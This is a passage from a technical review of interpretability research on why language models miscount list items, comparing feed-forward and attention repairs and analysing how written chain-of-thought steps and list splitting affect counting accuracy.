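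The result is not good evidence that feed-forward layers caused the errors either. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that feed-forward updates beat attention updates on general instruction and reasoning data, where counting plays no special role. The advantage remained when both had about the same number of trainable parameters. It may be easier to teach a model something new by updating its feed-forward layers. Garcia's comparison also matched the updates' rank but not their number of parameters. At equal rank, a feed-forward update has more parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it has about twice as many as an update to all the attention matrices.

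The comparison also comes from a single run whose setup is unclear. Updating queries and values gave 63.5% in this run but at least 94.5% in the main runs on the same task. The paper lists 0.13 million trainable parameters for the query update, which is enough for one layer, but 36 layers need 4.7 million. Either this figure is wrong or the comparison changed far less of the model than the main experiment did.

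### Seven models, different errors

If all models miscounted for the same reason, they should make similar mistakes. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this by giving seven chat models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asking how many items each list contained. The lists contained common English words, rare words, foreign words in one language, foreign words in several scripts, or random strings of letters and digits.

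| Model | Accuracy at 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy at 11, 13 and 15 | Wrong answers that are too low (common words) | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +36 points | 75% | 58% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +40 points | 46% | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10 points | 11% | 86% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +39 points | 92% | 45% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points | 94% | 38% | 46% |
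| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points | 95% | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | 99% | 43% | 54% |

The pattern is clearest in Qwen2.5-32B. For common words, it correctly counted every list of ten items but only 5% of lists of eleven, which it usually reported as twelve. Llama almost always counted too low, and OLMo's errors clustered on a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. The answers of the two Llama models in Venkatesh's tests of repeated words likewise clustered on 8 and 14. Models in the same family do not always share these biases. Gemma 2 9B was better at odd lengths than at even ones because its most common wrong answer was odd.

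Post-training appears to strengthen the preferences. Before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-32B already had a 47-point gap between even and odd lengths for common words, and tuning widened it to 77. Ait Hou and colleagues searched OLMo's training data for an excess of the numbers it prefers but found nothing that explained the preference.

Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though eleven random strings make up about 49 tokens and eleven common words make up 11. More fragments per item therefore do not make this task harder, although a common explanation for counting errors is that models split words into fragments and lose track of the items. Ait Hou and colleagues point out that random strings are also more distinctive, which may help models keep the items apart, so other effects of the input remain possible. The result also makes it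 unlikely that these models get the length simply from the position of the last token, because the number of tokens in a list of random strings does not match the number of items.

A second control used lists in which one item was a phrase such as "new york". In lists with an even number of items, Qwen2.5-32B gave the number of items in 65% to 78% of cases and the number of separate words in at most 12.5%. Odd lengths are less informative, as the results for eleven items show. There, 85% of answers were "12". Ait Hou and colleagues attribute this to the preference for even numbers, but 12 is also the number of separate words.

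When the models answered wrongly, probes on the last layer still recovered the true length in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% with shuffled labels. But these probes, too, may have detected length in tokens.

### Reversing a late feed-forward layer

Ait Hou and colleagues next asked whether one repair works in all models that do worse on odd lengths. The logit lens had pointed to late layers, and a breakdown of one late block attributed most of the push towards the wrong digit to its feed-forward layer, so they multiplied the output of one late feed-forward layer at a time by −0.5. To avoid choosing a layer that happened to suit their examples, they randomly split the wrong answers in half, picked the best of 16 layers on one half, and tested it on the other. They repeated this 20 times.

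The repair at the best layer corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. An earlier test on eight examples had suggested about 69% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen2.5-32B, which shows how much a small sample and a free choice of layer can inflate a repair's measured success.

The intervention also spoiled correct answers. In one test on Qwen, it fixed 84 wrong answers and broke 182 correct ones. Milder scaling of the same kind of layer in Qwen2.5-32B raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. Average accuracy over all lengths rose only from about 70% to 71%. The layer clearly influences which number the model tends to give, but scaling its output mostly replaces one bias with another.

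Adding a vector that points from the wrong count towards the correct one corrected 28% to 43% of errors in the three models, but it had a similar drawback. In Gemma, pushing a sample of correctly answered prompts away from the nearest favoured number cut accuracy on them from 100% to 35%.

Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the same error can have different causes in different models. The failed transfer to Gemma is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because Gemma and Qwen don't really make the same error. For common words, Gemma counted about 75% of lists of 10 correctly, 10% of lists of 11 or 12, and none of the longer ones, so most of its advantage on even lengths comes from lists of 10. Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted about 100% of lists of 10, 75% of lists of 12 and 85% of lists of 14, but at most 25% of lists of 11, 13 or 15.

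The researchers expected the repair to fail in Mistral-Small-24B, whose wrong answers were less concentrated on neighbouring numbers, but it corrected 28% of that model's errors, a larger share than in either Qwen model.

### Comparing the three locations

The errors of Qwen2.5-32B help test the claim that the output head is at fault. The model writes 13 as "1" followed by "3", so the same row of the output head scores the "3" in 13 and the "3" for a list of three items. With common words, the model was right about all lists of three and 90% of lists of five, but only 25% of lists of 13 and none of 15. The rows for "3" and "5" can therefore give the highest score when they receive a suitable vector. A fixed fault in those rows cannot explain the difference by itself, so the vectors that reach them must also differ. Ait Hou and colleagues also found that the rows for odd and even digits were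 not cleanly separated, although one might expect them to be if the output head favoured even numbers.

Late feed-forward layers account for some of that difference in Qwen, but the evidence does not single out one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, three analyses each gave a different layer. Layer 62 pushed hardest towards the wrong digit, reversing layer 52 fixed the most errors in the small sample, and layer 49 was selected most often in the repeated split tests. The preference for certain numbers may build up across several layers, in which case changing any of them could change the answer when the choice is close.

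The most useful evidence about attention is that the count became more precise after Garcia's update, because this concerns the signal that reaches the output head and not only the final score. But the training may have taught the model a new way to count instead of restoring one that had failed. Comparing the attention patterns before and after the update could help distinguish these two possibilities, as could testing the updated model on kinds of counting it wasn't trained on.

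A fairer comparison of the three locations would train the same number of parameters in each, use the same prompts, and report how many previously correct answers each repair makes wrong. It should also use randomly chosen components as controls, as Wang and Veitch did. This would show where counting is easiest to repair, but the original error could still come from elsewhere.

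## Counting in written steps

The fixes in the previous section all still require the model to produce the whole count in a single pass. A model can also write partial counts before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning and requires no change to the model's weights.

A language model makes one pass through its layers for every token it generates. Suppose it has to count 19 apples in three groups and first writes "part 1: 7, part 2: 4, part 3: 8". Until it writes the 7, that count exists only in its internal vectors, where 7 may lie close to 6 and 8. Choosing a token turns the count into one definite number, which may be wrong. The 7 is then part of the text, with its own embedding, and attention can look it up in every later pass. Because the 7 enters at the first layer, the next step can use all of the model's layers again, while the formal limits on depth apply to a single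 pass. To produce the total, the model only has to add three written numbers instead of counting nineteen apples.

### Letters inside tokens

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) described written counts as a substitute for the hidden state of a recurrent network. They asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, either directly or by writing down a running count. Tokenisers usually merge two to four neighbouring letters into one token. Spaces or commas put the letters in separate tokens, although a letter may still share a token with its separator. Adding quotation marks gives every letter its own token.

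| Format | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Commas and quotation marks | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Without written steps, the format hardly mattered for the longer strings, so letters merged into tokens were not the main obstacle in a single pass. They became an obstacle once the model counted step by step, because it had to identify the letters in each token. In longer plain strings, all its errors were undercounts, as expected if it missed letters inside tokens.

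Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also with written steps, reached 51% on longer plain strings, 91% with commas and 87% with quotation marks. Zhang, Cao and You suspect that the quotation marks made its written steps too long.

Later work suggests that tokenisation is less important as a general explanation. *CharBench* (2025) reports that accuracy in counting letters depends strongly on how often the letter occurs, and only weakly on how the tokeniser divides the word. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a word's letter count is the sum of the counts in its tokens. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", a model that has stored the number of r's in each token can add 1, 0 and 2. In a list, the separators mark what to count, so the model doesn't have to look inside the tokens. This fits the finding by Ait Hou and colleagues that lists were no harder to count when their items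 had more tokens.

A model can also spell a word out first, which has the same effect as the quotation marks, but the result depends on how well it spells. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of single tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B 59%, with more errors on later letters. Even at 94%, a model would spell a twelve-token string correctly only about half the time if the errors were independent.

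### Splitting a list into parts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied lists of one repeated word, in which tokenisation is less of a problem. They used vertical bars to divide each list into parts, with six to nine items per part for open models and 15 to 25 for stronger commercial ones. The model had to write the count for each part, then add the counts. The researchers also tested the bars and the written steps separately to distinguish their effects. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

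| Model and list length | Plain list, answer only | Plain list, written steps | Split list, answer only | Split list, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, 11–20 | 80% | 29% | 8% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, 31–40 | 2% | 0% | 3% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
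| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Splitting and written steps together gave the best result in every row, but neither helped reliably alone. Written steps on a plain list reduced Llama's accuracy from 80% to 29%, and splitting without written steps reduced it to 8%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained a lot from either change alone.

Splitting probably hurts because the internal count restarts at each bar. In the earlier study by Hasani and colleagues, models tended to output the largest running count stored in a list, which in a split list is the size of the largest part. For lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's matched this number.

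The comparison between plain and split lists is somewhat uneven. For split lists, the prompt required the model to write a number for each part, but for plain lists it only added "Let's count step by step". None of the four conditions required the model to number every item of a plain list.

Accuracy also falls faster with length than the extra parts alone would explain. A list of 11 to 20 items has about two parts and a list of 41 to 50 has about six, but the parts are no larger. If every part were equally easy to count, Qwen's 95% accuracy with two parts would imply about 86% with six, but it achieved 24%. Only some of the errors come from addition. Across all lengths, Qwen correctly added the numbers it had written in 86% of cases, but those numbers were right in only 53%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100% and 89%. Parts may be harder to count in longer lists because the model has to find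 the right one among more parts that consist of the same word.

### From partial counts to a total

Hasani and colleagues traced the partial counts through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. They used CountScope, which decodes a running count from a token's vectors, and found each part's count at its last item and last comma. The comma was more reliable. In later parts, the signal weakened at the last item and grew stronger at the following bar.

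The count then moves in two stages, both mainly in layers 19 to 23:

1. When the model writes the number for a part, attention peaks at that part's last item and last comma.
2. When it writes the total, attention goes to the numbers it has written and hardly at all to the original list.

Interventions on the model support this account. When the researchers set the vectors of a part's last comma and item to zero after the model had processed the list, the probability of the correct number for that part dropped sharply. They also blocked attention heads one at a time. Head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for writing the partial counts, and head 1 in the same layer mattered most for the total. Few other heads had much effect, which may mean that parallel routes compensate when one head is blocked.

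Third, they swapped one written step's vectors in layers 18 to 24 between two runs, without changing the text. Suppose one run has written 7, 4 and 8, and the other 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the second step's vectors should change the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12. The swap lowered the average log probability of the original total from about 0 to −8.4 and raised that of the new total from −10.2 to −2.9. This is strong evidence that the model uses these vectors. But a log probability of −2.9 means a probability of only about 5%, so the swap removed the old answer more reliably than it produced the new one.

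None of these experiments tested feed-forward layers separately. The researchers intervened on attention heads and on whole vectors, which contain the output of both kinds of layer. Attention can collect the written numbers, but softmax averages them, so to find the total the model has to combine the average with the number of parts or add the numbers some other way. A feed-forward layer could do this, but the study doesn't show whether one does.

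Evidence from a related task suggests that feed-forward layers may play a role. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to update one of 60 states after every input and write down each new state. The simplest example is adding numbers on a 60-minute clock. On a harder set of rules, also with 60 states, they replaced the output of one component of the model at a time. Replacing the output of late feed-forward layers had large effects, while replacing that of individual attention heads had little effect. The last feed-forward layer accounted for 72% of the rise in the correct state's score. They could match 90% of its neurons to a particular new state, because each of these neurons responded to the combinations of old state and input that lead to that state.

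This resembles an inventory of possible results, like the feed-forward layers in inventory-based counting. Attention is still needed, even though single heads have weak effects, because it has to bring the current input to the position where the model writes. The task also combines one state with one input at a time, whereas Qwen has to add several written numbers at once.

### Looking up one record at a time

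Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, tested how well models count items scattered through a long text. They inserted 1 to 20 sentences, each recording a different city's audit score, into essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked how many records there were. They compared direct answers with reasoning in twelve groups of models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. When models answered directly about the shortest texts, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

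The researchers examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B more closely, using texts of about 10,000 tokens. When these models answer directly, some heads spread their attention over all the records at once, and the resulting vectors are much harder to tell apart at high counts. The average vectors of neighbouring counts were much closer together between counts of 8 and 10 than between counts of 1 and 3, with only 6% of the distance in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. If the distance followed the start token's share of attention, which is 1/(1 + c) for a count of c, the figure would be about 8%. The results fit the crowding seen in the hand-built models, though other kinds of compression could produce similar numbers.

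When the models reason, they list the records, and certain heads attend mainly to the next record to be written. In one example, about 90% of the attention that a Qwen head gave to records went to the next city on the list. Removing 128 such heads from Qwen raised its rate of failing to write the next record by 60 percentage points, and removing six from Gemma raised its rate by 80 points. Removing random heads from the same layers raised the rate by only 10 points in Qwen and 7 in Gemma, although each comparison used just ten cases.

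To find out how the models keep their place, Shan and colleagues used unnumbered lists. They copied one item's vectors into the item before it, for example from the sixth item into the fifth. If this moved the model's place forward, the model should continue with the seventh record and skip the sixth. Qwen made this skip in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers copied an item's own vectors back. After a successful skip, the next record was almost always right too.

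Shan and colleagues interpret this as an internal counter, but the copied vectors also contain the name of the sixth city. A model could use that name to find its place in the text without storing the number 6. The result shows that the vectors guide the next look-up, but it doesn't show that they contain a count separate from the record.

The final answer comes mostly from the written list. Once the list was complete, setting the vectors of the original records to zero left accuracy unchanged at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Setting the list's vectors to zero reduced accuracy to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma. In this study, as in that of Hasani and colleagues, the model relies on what it has written instead of returning to the input.

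The evidence that written lists produce clearer running counts is less consistent. In one comparison, a simple classifier identified an item's place with 98% accuracy in Qwen's written list and 46% at the original records. But the researchers had selected correct lists with visible numbers, which could help the classifier. Across more varied lists, its accuracy was 59% in Qwen and 72% in Gemma.

Most of the gain does not require a separate reasoning mode. The researchers switched that mode off and told the models to list each record after a dash, without numbers, and then give the total. Qwen produced a complete, correctly ordered list and a correct total in 297 of 300 cases, and Gemma did so in 229.

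They also trained two four-layer models from scratch to count target letters among 256 shuffled characters. The model that first wrote out each matching letter reached 95% accuracy, while the one that answered directly reached 21%. Setting the vectors of the written letters to zero lowered the first model's accuracy only to 59%. The zeroed tokens kept their positions, so the model may have got part of the answer from the length of what it had written. They trained each model only once.

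### Identical and distinct items

The two studies seem to disagree about whether written steps help when the input isn't split. Most models that Hasani and colleagues tested gained little from written steps on plain lists, but all twelve groups that Shan and colleagues tested gained a lot on unsplit texts.

Whether the items differ from one another may explain much of this difference. Each audit record names a different city, so the last city on the written list shows where to continue, whereas writing "apple" again in a list of identical apples does not show which apple comes next. Bars help because they divide the list into parts that the model can count without looking up individual items. This explanation also fits Dai and Fan's results on strings such as "a, a, a", where switching reasoning off left the median counting limit unchanged.

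Training is another possible cause. The models in the newer study had learned to reason at length. So had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 20% to 60% on plain lists when it wrote out its steps. Testing the same models on identical and distinct items, with and without bars, would separate the two explanations.

Neither study isolates feed-forward layers, and Shan and colleagues leave the circuit that updates the count to future work. It is therefore still unclear what attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to written counting.

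### Skipped, repeated and invented items

If the model writes a number for each item or part, it never has to find a large total directly from the input in a single pass. It can add one to the last number or add a few partial counts, and its depth no longer limits the number of steps. If it lists the items without numbering them, it no longer has to search a long text at the end, but it still has to find the length of its own list in one pass. Shan and colleagues examined this final step only for lists of up to ten records, so the model could still have trouble telling high counts apart in longer lists.

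Every step also adds a chance of skipping or repeating an item. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the whole count is right with probability

(1 − γ)^N

With γ = 1%, the formula gives 82% for 20 items and 37% for 100. A version with an added constant failure rate predicted median accuracy to within about 4 percentage points at counts left out of the fit. That does not prove that the steps fail independently. The formula also needs a separate γ for each text length, and its predictions were far off when extended from texts of up to 20,000 tokens to longer ones.

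A model that loses its place does not always recover. When the researchers moved the model's place in the list back by one record, Qwen repeated a record in 29 of 30 trials, as expected, but then continued with the correct next record in only five of those 29. Gemma did so in 18 of 22.

In very long texts, writing out steps can make even an easy count harder. With a single record to count in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 cases when it answered directly, but in only 14 when it reasoned first. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, it reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens before answering. By then, nine of those outputs were repeating phrases, and the other three were still listing years, paragraph numbers or supposed records.
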